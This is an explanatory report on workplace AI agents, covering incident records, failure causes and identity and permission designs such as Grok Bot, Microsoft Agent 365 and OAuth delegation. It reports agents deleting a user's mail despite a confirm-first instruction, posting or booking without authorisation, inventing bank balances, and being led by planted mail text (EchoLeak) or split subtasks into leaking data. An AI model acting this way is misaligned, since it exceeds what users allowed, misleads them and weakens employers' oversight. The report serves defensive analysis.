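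Meta says that Android users must opt in to notification access, and that Mac users must confirm the relevant permissions twice. This conflicts with the colleague's account, which described access as a default. The accounts might differ because Meta's staff use different versions of Muse from the public, or because a user agreed to a setup page without realising that "notifications" included private messages. A columnist had also alleged that Muse had read private chats on his Mac. In the week of Reuters' report, Apple changed its operating system to give people more control over how agents use data.

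Employers have reason to care about agents on private phones. Even if an employee follows the rules and never connects the work mailbox to the agent, the company's mail and chat apps may still show notifications on the phone. An agent with permission to read notifications could see parts of those messages, and blocking outside apps from the company's mail service would not prevent it.

### Manifold's count of 59 incidents

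In late October 2026 the security company Manifold launched a public record of 59 incidents with AI agents since July 2025. *EqualAI CEO* (Vogel, 2026), an opinion article by the head of an organisation that promotes AI governance, reports that the median incident took 70 days to come to light and that a security control, such as monitoring software that raises an alarm, detected only 11 of the 59 (19%).

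The known facts suggest that people noticed the problem without an alert from a security tool in three of the four incidents. Yue saw her agent's commands on her phone, outside researchers found EchoLeak, and Muse's messages went directly to the people who complained about them. It is unclear whether a security tool detected the forum incident.

Vogel's article does not define an incident, and any such count depends heavily on the definition. EchoLeak became public a month before Manifold's period begins, and it has no known victim. Yue lost her own mail, with no attacker involved. Muse's messages could count as one incident or as more than twenty. Enkrypt AI handles such questions in its *Agent Incident Registry* with stated rules. It requires a source for every record, sets aside anything it cannot verify, and separates cases in which someone suffered real consequences from those in which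 a researcher showed that such consequences were possible.

Other counts are much higher than Manifold's. TECH+'s *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* (2026) reports that the Orca AI Incident Archive lists 354 security incidents from December 2024 to 22 September 2026, 127 with confirmed harm. That total includes cases in which attackers used agents as tools. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases of damage with no attacker. These counts cover different things and probably overlap, so they can't be added together. They also don't include the number of agents in use, so they can't be used to work out how often agents fail.

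All such records also favour cases that somebody publicised. *AI Hacking Incidents*, which tracks attackers' use of AI, acknowledges that its counts show "what got noticed and written up". Of its 289 entries, 201 come from a single independent publisher. Yue's post drew close to 10 million views because of her job. If an office manager had lost the same emails, the incident might have gone unreported. Meta features in three of the four incidents here, as Yue's employer or as the agent's maker. That may reflect reporters' interest in the company more than how carefully it runs its agents.

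The bias affects Manifold's other figures too. Of the 59 incidents, companies and users disclosed 42 in the latest four months, more than ten a month, and 17 in the year before that. Agents also became far more common and journalists more interested in them, so the rise does not mean that a typical agent became more dangerous. The 70-day median is probably too low as an estimate for all incidents, because the record excludes those that are still secret. It also doesn't necessarily measure how long a problem went unnoticed. Microsoft knew about EchoLeak for months before the public did, and publishing before the fix would have helped attackers.

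The 19% probably understates how well security controls work, since an attempt that a control blocks at once may never become an incident. Manifold sells software that monitors agents on company computers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Manifold raises $8M to secure autonomous AI agents on enterprise endpoints* (2026), so it has a commercial interest in the gap. Still, the figure is a reasonable warning to employers who assume that existing security tools will detect when an agent goes wrong.

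Better figures would require companies to report unpublicised failures. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a scheme proposed by a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, in which participants would disclose certain agent mishaps and preserve detailed records of them. Those records might be more useful than a count of incidents, because public databases rarely include an agent's logs and outsiders often have to guess at causes, as they still do with Yue's inbox.

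### Sorting the failures by cause

In Yue's case, the software most likely stopped applying a limit she had stated. An approval prompt enforced by the harness would have prevented the deletions. Typing "Confirm before acting" into a chat works only if the model follows the instruction, whereas the harness can block a command until the user approves it, whatever remains in the model's context. CoClaw notes that OpenClaw's documentation describes plans that wait for a user's approval, though it is not publicly known whether Yue had set this up. Hundreds of separate prompts would have risked causing approval fatigue, the habit of agreeing without reading, but a single prompt for the "Nuclear option" command would have been easy to refuse.

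Read-only access would have been simpler still. Yue had asked for suggestions, which require only reading, and the command to trash her mail would have failed. It would have been less convenient, because she would have had to delete the emails herself or grant a second permission after seeing the list. A better log would have changed little because she was already watching the commands arrive. A stop button that worked from her phone would have saved most of the mail.

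The forum post is a case of overstepping, in which an agent takes a further step that nobody authorised. In a smaller example from Vogel, the investor Jason Yeh asked the agent Instinct to find open dinner reservations, and it booked a table, leaving him with a $200 cancellation fee. A request for confirmation before the booking would have solved his problem. At Meta, such a request would have prevented the unapproved post but perhaps not the exposure, because the engineer could have approved the advice without noticing its flaw. Removing the agent's permission to post might not have prevented the exposure either, since the engineer could have pasted the text into the forum.

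A stronger safeguard would have been to require a second person's approval for any change that opens customer data to more employees. This would also catch bad advice from a human colleague. Logs matter more here than in Yue's case. An alarm for sudden increases in access might have shortened the two hours, and Meta's statement that it has no evidence of anyone viewing the data is only as reliable as its record of who opened what. Crawford wants an audit of the whole "agent train" to show what went wrong and who was responsible. For the forum post, that audit would have to trace events from the engineer's request to the colleague's change, using the records of two people and an agent.

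Hostile input caused EchoLeak. An approval prompt would not have helped, because few people would think of displaying an answer as an action that needs permission. Narrower access would have prevented the leak. If Copilot had kept mail from unknown senders out of searches that also covered confidential files, the planted text and the secrets would not have been in the same context. Employees would have got worse answers, though, since much of what they want to know is in mail from customers. A log of attempts to load outside addresses from Copilot's answers would not have stopped an attack, but Microsoft could have used it afterwards to find out whether one had taken place.

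The Signal reminder resulted from excess access, meaning that the agent could reach more than its user realised. The direct remedy is to limit access, ideally app by app, so that a person can let Muse read delivery notifications but not messages from family. A prompt the first time Muse read a Signal notification would have had a similar effect. Agents inside companies can also have more access than people realise. At Amazon Web Services, a person misconfigured an agent's permissions, and the agent deleted and recreated a live system, causing a 13-hour outage, according to a Financial Times report cited by Axios.

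The bank balances Muse gave were either invented or another person's data, and none of the usual controls would have prevented it from inventing them. Limiting the agent's access would not help, because it needs no access to make up a number, and it makes little sense to ask users whether they want to receive a message. The most useful control here is a log. If the run history shows that Muse never retrieved a balance, it invented the figures. If the history shows another customer's data, the separation between users' virtual machines failed, which would be far more serious. Meta can check this, but companies that run their own agents may lack the records to do so. When EqualAI, Vogel's organisation, took executives through a simulated crisis at an invented company, the audit trails contained too little to reconstruct what the agent had done.

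## Grok Bot: an agent that signs in as the employee

How much an employer can reconstruct after an incident depends partly on whose name the agent works under. Grok Bot works under the employee's name and has no account of its own in the company's mail or accounting software, so those systems treat it as the person who set it up. SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) presented it in August as a team of always-on agents that sign in to the tools a user already has and return to the user only when something needs approval. SpaceXSI, earlier called SpaceXAI, runs it on the servers of Cursor, a coding-software business that joined the company that month, so Grok Bot's accounts and administrator pages carry Cursor's name.

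### One computer for all of an employee's Bots

Each employee gets a virtual machine hosted in the United States, with a browser, a file system and a command line. The employee can run several Bots on it, each with its own name, job and conversation. SpaceXSI's *Use the computer and apps* explains that the Bots keep working while the employee's laptop is closed, and that files and sign-ins stay on the virtual machine between tasks.

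All of an employee's Bots share everything on this machine, which other employees' Bots cannot reach. Suppose a sales manager has one Bot for booking travel and another for updating commission payments. Once she signs in to the payroll site for the commission Bot, the travel Bot can open the site too. SpaceXSI's *Approvals, security, and privacy* warns users not to treat separate Bots as a security boundary.

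Bots get into company software in two ways. In the first, the employee signs in through the hosted browser with the employer's identity provider, which checks staff logins for the company's applications. SpaceXSI's *Grok Bot security* compares this to enrolling a new laptop. The comparison is fair because the employer's rules on session length apply to the hosted browser as they would to a laptop. In the second, the software fills in a password the employee has saved, without showing it to the model. If a site requires a passkey, the employee must take control of the hosted computer to complete that step.

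In an October version of SpaceXSI's *Grok Bot security*, the Bot handed the computer to the employee for every login and two-factor check. By 31 October, Cursor's *Grok Bot for Teams and Enterprise* described Bots that fill in saved logins, and a Bot can now also read a one-time code sent to a connected mailbox. This saves the employee some interruptions, but a fresh login is no longer good evidence that the employee was at the keyboard.

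The second way the Bot can get access to an account is through a connected app. The employee authorises an app such as Gmail or Slack, and the token stays on Cursor's servers. To send an email, the Bot asks those servers to make the request and receives only the result. Because the Bot never has the token, a malicious web page can't trick it into revealing the token, but the page might still trick it into sending an email.

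### Limits on where a Bot can connect

On the Enterprise plan, an administrator can set a policy that restricts which sites the hosted computers reach. Without a policy, the computers can reach any site. A clinic could allow only its mail service and scheduling system, so that a Bot influenced by planted text would have fewer places to send patient records.

By default, the list does not cover connected apps, because they send their requests from Cursor's servers rather than from the employee's hosted computer. An administrator must turn on a separate setting to include them. Blocking an app also leaves the same service's website open, according to SpaceXSI's *Grok Bot security FAQ*. If an administrator blocks only the Gmail app, Bots can still reach Gmail through its website.

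Since version 1.0, released on 2 November, administrators have also been able to block up to 50 named sites and leave the rest of the web open. SpaceXSI calls this a best-effort measure, because a request to a site's IP address still gets through.

Employers on the cheaper Teams plan get none of these network controls. For most of them, Grok Bot is on by default for every member, and SpaceXSI's *Grok Bot for teams and enterprises* states that there is no switch to turn it off.

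### Stopping a Bot and removing its access

If an employee's Bot is sending customers the wrong prices, the quickest way for an administrator to stop it is to terminate the employee's hosted computer, which stops every Bot running on it. Only Enterprise customers can do this. The employee's next session starts a new computer with the same disk and files.

Terminating the computer does not remove access. Permanently deleting it erases its files, but the employee then starts again on an empty one. The tokens for connected apps also remain, because they were never stored on the machine.

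To remove Grok Bot's access, an administrator has to take the employee off the team or turn the Bot off for the employee's group, then revoke the employee's sessions in the identity provider. Someone also has to withdraw the authorisation for any connected apps in Google, Slack or whichever service issued it. The Bot has no account of its own that the administrator could disable while leaving the employee's active. Revoking the sessions usually signs the employee out too, which interrupts their work and is a reason to hesitate when there is little evidence of a problem.

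An employee who wants to get rid of a troublesome Bot is more likely to delete it. SpaceXSI's *Create and manage Bots* warns that this erases the Bot's conversations, memory and routines, which are saved jobs that run on a schedule or in response to an event. Files and sign-ins can remain on the shared computer, where the employee's other Bots can use them. After an incident, this is close to the worst outcome for the employer, because the conversation in which the employee gave the instruction is gone while the Bot's sessions may stay open. It would be better to pause the routines, save a copy of the conversation and revoke the access before deleting the Bot. Hiding a Bot from the sidebar doesn't pause its routines.

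### The case for borrowing the employee's identity

SpaceXSI defends the design by saying that a Bot can never have more access than its owner, that every action remains attributable to a named member, and that there is no separate machine identity to create, renew or audit. The wording is the same in the page's October version and in the one dated 23 November.

The argument about access is stronger than it may look, because a company has already decided what its employees may open. If a marketing assistant can't see the payroll, her Bot can't either, and nobody has to design new permissions for it. An agent with its own account needs its own permissions, and an administrator in a hurry may make them too broad. The marketing assistant could then see the payroll by asking the agent.

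Having a named owner also helps the employer know whom to ask when something odd happens overnight. It may not know if the log shows an account called "automation-07" that a contractor created two years ago. The saving in administration matters most when people leave. The IT department disables the leaver's account as usual, and the hosted browser's sessions end with it. A separate agent account could keep working for months after everyone had forgotten it. For a firm of ten people with no security staff, this may be the best reason to choose the design.

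### More access than the task needs

The employee's access limits what the Bot can do, but that access can be very broad. A finance director may be able to see every salary, approve payments and sign contracts. A Bot that chases her overdue invoices needs only to read one ledger and send one kind of email, but it may be able to use all of her access. She uses most of that access rarely and with some care, and her colleagues gave it to her on that understanding.

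SpaceXSI recognises the problem and advises employees to sign the Bot's browser in to "accounts sized to the task". It also advises using service accounts, which belong to a program rather than a person, where the other software supports them. If a job needs its own computer and credentials, SpaceXSI suggests giving the job its own Cursor user. This is sensible advice, but an employer that follows it must create and manage separate identities, which the design was supposed to make unnecessary.

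When SpaceXSI (2026) put Grok Bot to work on its own customers' support tickets, it first limited the Bot to internal notes and required human approval for every action that changed anything. It later added traces, step-by-step records of each run, so staff could see where the Bot had gone wrong. SpaceXSI reports that the combined support team has since handled a 175% increase in tickets without hiring. This is the vendor's account of its own product, but it suggests that a deployment can start with narrow access and still be useful.

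### A message at 02:10

Suppose a message sent from a purchasing manager's account at 02:10 on 2 December accepts a supplier's 9% price rise. In the morning she says she was asleep. Her Bot handles supplier mail, so it may have sent the message. She may also have sent it herself and regretted it, or someone may have stolen her password. The hour is weak evidence of who sent it, because SpaceXAI advertises Grok Bot for overnight work, such as finding job candidates and preparing messages to them for review in the morning.

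The mail system records the message's text, recipient and time, and lists the purchasing manager as the sender. If the Bot drafted the message in Gmail, it also carries her usual signature. If the Bot used the Gmail app, the company's Google administrator can find an application called Grok among those the manager has authorised, which shows that the Bot could have sent the message. A log may also link this particular message to Grok, depending on the mail service and how much detail the company keeps.

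If the Bot used the hosted browser, the best clue in the mail system is the network address. Hosted computers normally connect from a range that all Grok Bot customers share, and the vendor will tell a customer what it is. But employees are allowed by default to route a Bot's web traffic through their own desktop computers, and the message then seems to come from the purchasing manager's home. She can also take control of the hosted computer at any time, so a click from Cursor's address range may have been hers.

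The administrative audit log, available only on the Enterprise plan, records changes to the set-up. It could show that she created the Bot in October, connected Gmail a week later and then added a routine for supplier mail. It does not record sent messages, so an administrator can't tell from the lack of an entry at 02:10 who sent the message.

Action Recording, which logs what Bots do, could answer the question. It is also available only to Enterprise customers and is off by default, and Cursor keeps the entries for 90 days. If the employer had turned it on, there should be an entry at 02:10 for a call to the Gmail app. The entry would include the outcome and whether the automatic reviewer, the employer's own security check or the purchasing manager had allowed the call. Approval by the purchasing manager would cast doubt on her account. A routine run at the same minute would suggest that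 the Bot had acted unattended.

Even so, the Action Recording entry would leave out the message text and the details that the Bot passed to the app, so an investigator would have to match the entry to the email by time. This is easy if the Bot sent one message at 02:10, but harder if it sent thirty in a minute. The browser route leaves less evidence. The employer would see which pages the Bot opened, how long it worked and how many actions it took, but not what it clicked or typed. A visit to the mail site from 02:08 to 02:11 would make the Bot the likely sender but would not prove that it sent the email.

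If recording was on and shows that the Bot did nothing between midnight and six, the employer should ask the purchasing manager again and then check for a stolen password. If recording was off, turning it on the next morning won't recover a record of what the Bot did overnight.

None of these three records contains the instruction, which is in the purchasing manager's conversation with her Bot. Administrators can delete a personal Bot but can't open it. SpaceXSI's security page listed an optional export of conversation text in October but no longer does. The employer therefore depends on the manager to show the conversation, and she can erase it by deleting the Bot.

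The records may also be deleted before anyone investigates. Cursor's copy of the 02:10 entry expires on 2 March, perhaps before anyone disputes the supplier's first invoice at the new price. An employer can avoid losing the entries by sending them to its own system. A newer setting lets Enterprise administrators have messages to and from Bots deleted automatically after as little as 30 days. An employer that chose 30 days would have a record in February that the Bot sent something, but no record of what anyone had asked it to do.

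The product already has a partial remedy. If the employer allows it, an employee can claim a separate email address for Bots to use. Mail that a routine writes from this address waits as a draft until the employee presses "Send", and the recipient can see that it did not come from the employee's usual account. The draft rule covers only this address. If the purchasing manager's Bot had used a separate address, the supplier would probably have received nothing at 02:10.

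### Whose name is on a Team Bot's work

The Bots described so far each belong to one person. In late September, SpaceXSI's *Team Bots* (2026) introduced Bots that colleagues share. SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026) presents these shared Bots as a main feature of the November release and describes how they join Slack, Microsoft Teams and video calls.

When a colleague talks to a Team Bot in private, it usually works on that colleague's hosted computer and asks before using their accounts. The name in a log is then still that of the person who gave the instruction. In a Slack channel, the Bot works on its own computer. Wherever colleagues use the Bot, they can use the apps, files and secrets that its owner or Managers (the people who help run it) have added.

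The difficulty is greatest with shared logins. Suppose Dana, the head of sales, is a Manager of a Team Bot and shares her login to the customer database with it. On Tuesday Ravi, a trainee, asks the Bot in Slack to merge duplicate customers, and it merges two companies that only have similar names. The database records the merge as Dana's, though she was on a train and knew nothing about the request. The Bot used Dana's access to make a change well beyond what Ravi's own access allows.

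Shared logins are off by default, and SpaceXSI recommends leaving them off unless everyone is meant to act through one Manager's account. The setting is absent from Cursor's page of 31 October, so it appears to have been added in version 1.0 or soon after. Administrators can now also restrict the sharing of Bots to themselves, although by default any member may share one. The security page still lists only one exception to the rule that Bots act as the signed-in member, which is that team-managed connectors may use the credentials of a team or a service account. Using those credentials hides who made the request but doesn't attribute it to the wrong colleague.

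Slack makes part of the investigation easier. Ravi's request is in the channel under his name, and only the person who made a request can answer its approval prompt in a Slack thread. That is better evidence of an instruction than a private conversation that its owner can delete. But another setting, on by default where available, lets people in the company's Slack workspace use some Team Bots without a Grok Bot account. And in chats where nobody can answer a prompt, Team Bots run without the automatic reviewer unless an administrator enforces it.

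Anthropic instead gives Claude Tag, an agent that works in shared Slack channels, its own account in each system it uses. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* argues that when several people steer an agent, no one person's permissions are always the right ones. With that design, the customer database would have recorded the agent's name instead of Dana's, though someone would still have had to look in Slack to find Ravi.

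## Microsoft Agent 365: an agent with an identity of its own

Microsoft sells tools for giving agents their own accounts across a company. Employers that use Microsoft 365 keep their staff accounts in Microsoft Entra, the directory that checks logins and controls what each person can open. Entra Agent ID adds agents to that directory as a separate kind of identity. Administrators use Agent 365, which is built around Entra Agent ID, to list a company's agents, monitor what they do and restrict them. Microsoft (2026) put Agent 365 on general sale on 1 May for $15 per user per month, or as part of the Microsoft 365 E7 plan.

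### The register of agents

The core of Agent 365 is a register of the agents in an organisation, whether Microsoft or another company made them. An administrator only has to connect a platform such as Amazon Bedrock or Salesforce once for its agents to appear in the register, along with their owners and the tools they use. For some platforms, the administrator can also see what people asked an agent to do, what it did and whether it succeeded.

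An agent can be in the register without having an Entra identity. Microsoft's *Agent registry convergence* explains that Agent 365 shows the complete inventory, while the Entra administration pages show only agents with an Entra identity. Administrators know that the other agents exist but have no Entra accounts to restrict for them. Conversely, some older templates for agent identities don't appear in the register until someone registers them.

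Organisations had registered more than 50 million agents by 17 November, according to Microsoft (2026). The figure counts registrations, so it may include many agents that nobody uses.

The register can also help with unsanctioned agents. In May, Microsoft let customers in its preview programme see which of their Windows computers ran OpenClaw and block the common ways of running it. These controls do not cover an agent like Muse on an employee's private phone.

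### An agent's account, from creation to deletion

Suppose a company builds an agent to chase overdue invoices for its offices in Leeds and Lyon. Microsoft's *Agent 365 Identity*, which still carried a preview notice in June, describes three parts of such an agent's identity. The blueprint is a template that sets the permissions every copy starts with. Each office gets an instance, a working copy with its own identifier. An instance can have one "agentic user", an account that resembles a colleague's. With the right licences, this account has a mailbox and file storage and appears in the organisation chart, and staff can mention the agent by name in Teams.

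The account has no password or passkey, so nobody can trick the agent into typing one on a fake login page. It also can't complete a second login check, and Microsoft exempts it from that requirement. The agent proves its identity with the blueprint's credentials. The blueprint is worth protecting for that reason, and because an error in its permissions affects both Leeds and Lyon.

A named person is responsible for the agent. Advania's *Agent 365 what's clear and what isn't*, a forum post from an IT services company, notes that administrators can see who owns or sponsors each agent. They can also set an end date for access and require access reviews, in which someone must periodically confirm that the agent still needs its permissions.

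Entra's Conditional Access policies, the rules it applies before letting an account in, cover agents as well as people. An employer could use one to block any agent that Microsoft's software rates as risky. In November Microsoft (2026) also extended temporary privileges to agents, as a preview. The Leeds agent might then be allowed to change the ledger only during the last two days of each month.

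Because the agent has its own identity, an administrator can stop it without locking anyone out. Microsoft's November announcement describes controls that restrict a risky agent on an employee's computer while the employee keeps their own access. With Grok Bot, revoking the sessions usually signs the employee out as well.

Microsoft says employers can use Purview, its compliance software, to audit what agents do. When an administrator deletes an instance, Entra deletes its agentic user too, so retiring the Lyon agent doesn't leave a working account behind. An employer that may need the agent's mail as evidence should save a copy before deleting the instance.

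### Acting alone and acting for a signed-in user

An agent with an Entra identity can work in two ways, and they produce different records.

In the first, the agent uses its own account and permissions. Microsoft recommends this for scheduled jobs, background work and mail from the agent's own mailbox. If such an agent had sent the purchasing manager's disputed message at 02:10, the supplier would have seen the agent's address, and nobody would have asked the manager whether she had sent it herself.

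In the second, which Microsoft calls the on-behalf-of flow, a signed-in user gives the agent a token. The agent exchanges it for another that lets it act with the user's permissions, "as if the user is performing" the action. Microsoft recommends this for reading a person's mail, calendar and files. Most of what a personal agent does falls into this category, because tasks such as sorting an employee's inbox require access to it. The recipient of a message may see only the employee's name, but the employer's logs can identify the agent as well.

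Giving an agent its own account makes attribution easier, but it can also give people access they lack themselves, as with the marketing assistant who could see the payroll by asking an agent. The log would show that the agent opened the payroll, but the employer would also need a record of the request to find out who had asked. Agent 365 can show that record only for supported platforms.

### Specialist dots in Agent 365

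OpenAI plans to offer some of its agents through Microsoft's Agent 365. Its Japanese launch announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), discusses bringing specialist dots, which are meant for organisations, into the system. Sina Finance's *OpenAI ：正与微软合作，将专业版 Dots 智能体接入* (2026) reported that OpenAI was working with Microsoft on this and that the integration would include Microsoft's governance and security controls.

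The plan doesn't cover the dot that an employee sets up for themselves. OpenAI describes that dot as "an extension of you", and Reynar points out that it works on the employee's behalf. An accounts department could therefore have a specialist dot with its own directory entry, while each clerk has a personal dot that uses the clerk's connected accounts.

The plan's progress is unclear. Microsoft's November announcement lists OpenAI among the platforms whose agents automatically receive an Entra Agent ID, with the rollout due to finish in December. The announcement doesn't mention dots, and the feature is a preview whose capabilities vary by platform. Dots that are switched on in an employer's ChatGPT workspace may therefore not have identities in Entra.

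### A token that names two parties

When an agent acts on behalf of a user, the record should ideally identify both. OAuth, the family of standards behind most "connect" buttons, has supported this since 2020 through its token exchange standard, RFC 8693. A program can present one token representing the user and another representing itself, and receive a new token that identifies both.

Suppose Lena works in accounts and asks an agent to prepare payment reminders. The important part of its token might look like this:

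```
{
  "sub": "lena",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" },
  "scope": "invoices.read drafts.write"
}
```

The "sub" (subject) field identifies the person the token represents, and the "act" (actor) field identifies who is using it. A real token also has an expiry time and usually a digital signature, which lets the service detect if the agent changes Lena's name to the finance director's.

Without the "act" field, the invoice system would receive only Lena's name. RFC 8693 calls this "impersonation" and the version with both names "delegation". Microsoft's on-behalf-of flow has the same purpose but is older than the standard and uses a different request format.

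### Working out what the agent may do

Naming the agent doesn't settle what it may do. The usual principle is that an action must pass every limit that applies. In set notation, the agent's effective permission is

P = U ∩ E ∩ S₁ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ

where U is what the user may do, E is what the employer allows agents to do, and each S is the scope of one delegation in the chain. The symbol ∩ means intersection, the set of actions that appear in both sets.

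Lena is allowed to read invoices, write drafts and send mail to anyone. Her employer bars agents from sending mail outside the company. She limits this task to reading invoices and writing drafts.

| Action | Lena may do it | Employer allows agents to | Task covers it | Invoice agent may do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write drafts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
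| Send mail inside the company | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Send mail outside the company | Yes | No | No | No |

The agent can prepare a reminder, but Lena has to send it. The employer's ban makes no difference to this task because Lena's own limit is stricter. If she got tired of pressing "Send" and let the agent send reminders itself, it could write to her colleagues, but the ban would still stop it from writing to customers.

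If Lena moves to marketing and loses access to invoices, the agent should lose access too. That will happen only if the invoice system checks her current permissions, rather than those she had when the agent received its token.

### Passing part of the task to another agent

The invoice agent now hands the writing to a drafting agent, with a scope limited to drafts. The drafting agent gets only the permissions that both this scope and the earlier limits allow, so it can only write drafts. Even if the invoice agent had mistakenly granted it permission to send mail, the drafting agent couldn't do so, because the invoice agent had no such permission to pass on.

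RFC 8693 lets a token record the handover by placing one "act" field inside another. The drafting agent appears as the current actor, the invoice agent inside it as the previous one, and Lena remains the subject. An investigator could then read the whole chain from one token. But under the standard, services should base access decisions on the current actor and treat earlier ones as information only. The standard also doesn't require the new scope to be narrower than the old one, so the server that issues the tokens has to enforce that limit.

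The intersection doesn't stop one agent from giving another the contents of a record that the second has no permission to read. The drafting agent can't open the invoice, so the invoice agent has to give it the customer's name, the amount and the due date. That is harmless for one reminder, but it would be less so if the record contained a salary or a diagnosis.

### What researchers have proposed and tested

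*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of this design for agents in general. A signed delegation token links a user's identity token to a token describing the agent, and states what the agent may do for that user. The proposal builds on OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related standard for logins, so that companies could reuse their existing systems. It also suggests translating a user's ordinary-language instructions into formal access rules that someone could inspect. The paper doesn't test whether employees would set sensible limits.

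Ibrahim and Li (2026) argue in *Overlaying Governance* that tokens are too rigid for delegating authority to agents. A token's contents are fixed when a server issues it, but an agent may come up with actions that nobody listed in advance. A chain of agents also needs a chain of nested tokens. Ibrahim and Li instead treat a delegation as a condition that the system checks at each request. An employee might let an agent read her mailbox only while the agent operates inside the company network, or let it edit proposals but not budgets.

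The method stores permissions as a graph of relationships, such as "Lena owns this folder" or "this agent acts for Lena". It adds the agents' relationships alongside the company's existing rules without changing those rules, and an action must satisfy both. An employer could therefore keep its current rules about who may open which documents and add limits for agents separately.

Ibrahim and Li prove mathematically that the added layer preserves existing decisions and grants agents only authority they should have. They also measured how much it slows permission checks in large synthetic models of organisations. This is useful evidence about correctness and speed, but it doesn't show how the method copes with a real company's out-of-date records. If Lena moved to marketing in March and nobody updated the graph, the rules could work as written and still give the wrong permissions.

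Ibrahim and Li also require agents to have their own identities but to operate only with a delegation from a user. Part of Microsoft's product conflicts with this requirement, because it supports agents that act independently with their own permissions. Such agents suit a nightly backup, where no particular employee needs to be involved, but they remove U from the formula.

*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) describes a problem that can remain after every access check has succeeded. One agent reads one set of data, another reads a second set, and a third combines the results for an employee. Each agent may have had permission for its own step, yet the combined answer may reveal something the employee shouldn't know. Tallam points out that completely solving prompt injection wouldn't fix this.

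Some experimental evidence supports this concern. Tallam cites an attack that broke a legitimate request into subtasks that each looked harmless but together violated company policy. It succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios. Intersecting permissions wouldn't necessarily stop it, because each subtask can stay within the permitted scope.

An agent can also keep acting after it loses its authorisation if the service checks only when its token expires. For example, an agent that has a one-hour token and performs one action a second could perform another 3,000 actions after losing its authorisation at ten minutes. Tallam describes a proposal by Parakhin to limit the number of actions between checks instead. With a limit of 50, the agent could perform at most 50 more actions, however fast it worked.

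Tallam's survey also covers a token design by Prakash that adds a record to the token at each handover. In tests, software using the design rejected all 600 attempted attacks and took about 0.05 milliseconds to verify a token. But the design doesn't deal with combined information. Tallam concludes that researchers have solved parts of the problem but have no complete architecture. The survey also gives preliminary evidence, from a business AI platform in use, that such failures already occur in ordinary operation, without an attacker.

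### The state of NIST's work

In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. The paper proposes a project to demonstrate how companies could apply existing standards, including OAuth, and asks for comments. NIST also announced a broader initiative on standards for AI agents that month. The concept paper is an early step, and employers and vendors don't have to follow it.

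Other groups are working on the same gap. Tallam mentions a white paper from the OpenID Foundation and a proposed extension of OpenID Connect that would identify agents and verify chains of delegation. In August, Reid and colleagues still listed agent identity standards among the missing pieces that other controls depend on. Until such standards are finished, an employer comparing Agent 365 with a rival product has to rely largely on each vendor's description.

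### More accounts to manage

The obvious objection to giving agents separate identities is the work involved. For a company of 40 people with three agents each, Agent 365 would cost $7,200 a year at the May price. Agents that act on behalf of a licensed user need no Agent 365 licence of their own, but an agent with its own mailbox needs a suitable Microsoft 365 licence. Reviewing each of the 120 agents every three months, at five minutes per review, would take 40 hours a year, and a busy manager may well approve them all in one hour instead.

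Microsoft acknowledges part of the problem. In its November announcement about Entra, it warns that agents inherit unnecessary privileges and access that never expires, and that the current backlog of identity work will later become a security problem with agents. A company that forgets to close former employees' accounts will probably also forget to remove access from agents it no longer uses.

If agents borrowed their users' identities, the company would still have the same 120 agents, but its directory wouldn't list them. A very small firm may prefer to avoid the extra administration, but it's hard to see how a company with hundreds of agents that can change customer records could manage them without a list.

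### Dependence on one supplier

An employer that relies on Agent 365 may have Microsoft check its agents' logins, rate their risk and keep their logs, and may also buy some of those agents from Microsoft. To switch to another supplier later, it has to recreate the agents' identities and policies there. The new supplier may have no equivalent of Microsoft's agentic user, which has its own mailbox and a place in the organisation chart.

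This dependence matters more for a company that manages its staff accounts with another supplier, because it would be taking on a new dependence for the sake of its agents. If staff already log in through Entra, the company has already accepted most of it.

In return, the employer gets one place from which to find agents built on several platforms and withdraw their access. This saves time in an emergency, when staff would otherwise have to search several administration pages for the right control. But Agent 365 may not be able to stop every agent it lists. When Microsoft added connections to Amazon's and Google's platforms in May, it described starting, stopping and deleting their agents from Agent 365 as coming soon. An employer should try to stop a harmless test agent on each platform before relying on the feature.

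### Services that cannot read the token

A token that names Lena and her agent helps only if the receiving service can process both names. An old accounting package may accept only a username and password. A newer one may accept the token but ignore the "act" field and record the change as Lena's. Entra's logs would then show that the agent obtained a token, and someone would have to match that entry to the accounting record by comparing times, much as with Grok Bot.

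Ibrahim and Li note that the service holding the data ultimately controls access to it. Neither Microsoft nor the employer can make another company's software check for an agent. The employer can often create a separate account for the agent in the accounting package so that the agent's name appears in the log, but the employer may have to pay for another seat and set the permissions by hand.

Microsoft also offers Windows 365 for Agents, a cloud computer on which an agent can use applications under its own identity. It launched in May as a US-only preview. It separates the agent's session from Lena's, but the agent still needs an account in the accounting package if that package has its own login.

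### Actions that are permitted but unwise

Lena's agent could make the same mistake as the design firm's agent and draft a demand for payment by Friday after she has agreed by phone to give the customer more time. Every permission check would succeed, because Lena may read invoices and write drafts, her employer lets agents do both, and the task covers both, but these checks don't test whether the demand is a good idea.

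Limiting the agent to drafts protects Lena here because she has to open the message before it goes out. It also means she has to read every reminder, which is part of the work she hoped to hand over. If the employer lifts its ban on external mail to save her the time, the agent will be allowed to send a reminder that breaks her promise as well as one that keeps it. To stop the wrong one, a person or another AI model has to check the content of the message.

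## OpenAI's dots and the limits of asking for approval

OpenAI's dots use both kinds of check, a person's approval and a separate review before the dot acts. OpenAI advertises them for workplace tasks that include scheduling meetings, arranging travel and debugging computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Mistakes in these tasks can range from a badly timed meeting that wastes a few minutes to a bad command on a live system that closes a business for a day, so dots need some way to separate the actions they may take alone from those that need the user's approval.

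### What a dot may do alone

The user first chooses which apps to connect, then sets preferences for what the dot may do on its own, in what OpenAI calls Custom Rules. An office manager might want her dot to move internal meetings freely but ask before it writes to anyone outside the company. She would still have to decide whether a meeting with the company's outside auditor counts as internal.

OpenAI's examples of the forgotten invoice and the television refund distinguish reading information from doing something that affects another person. The user can also review a dot's work and redirect it.

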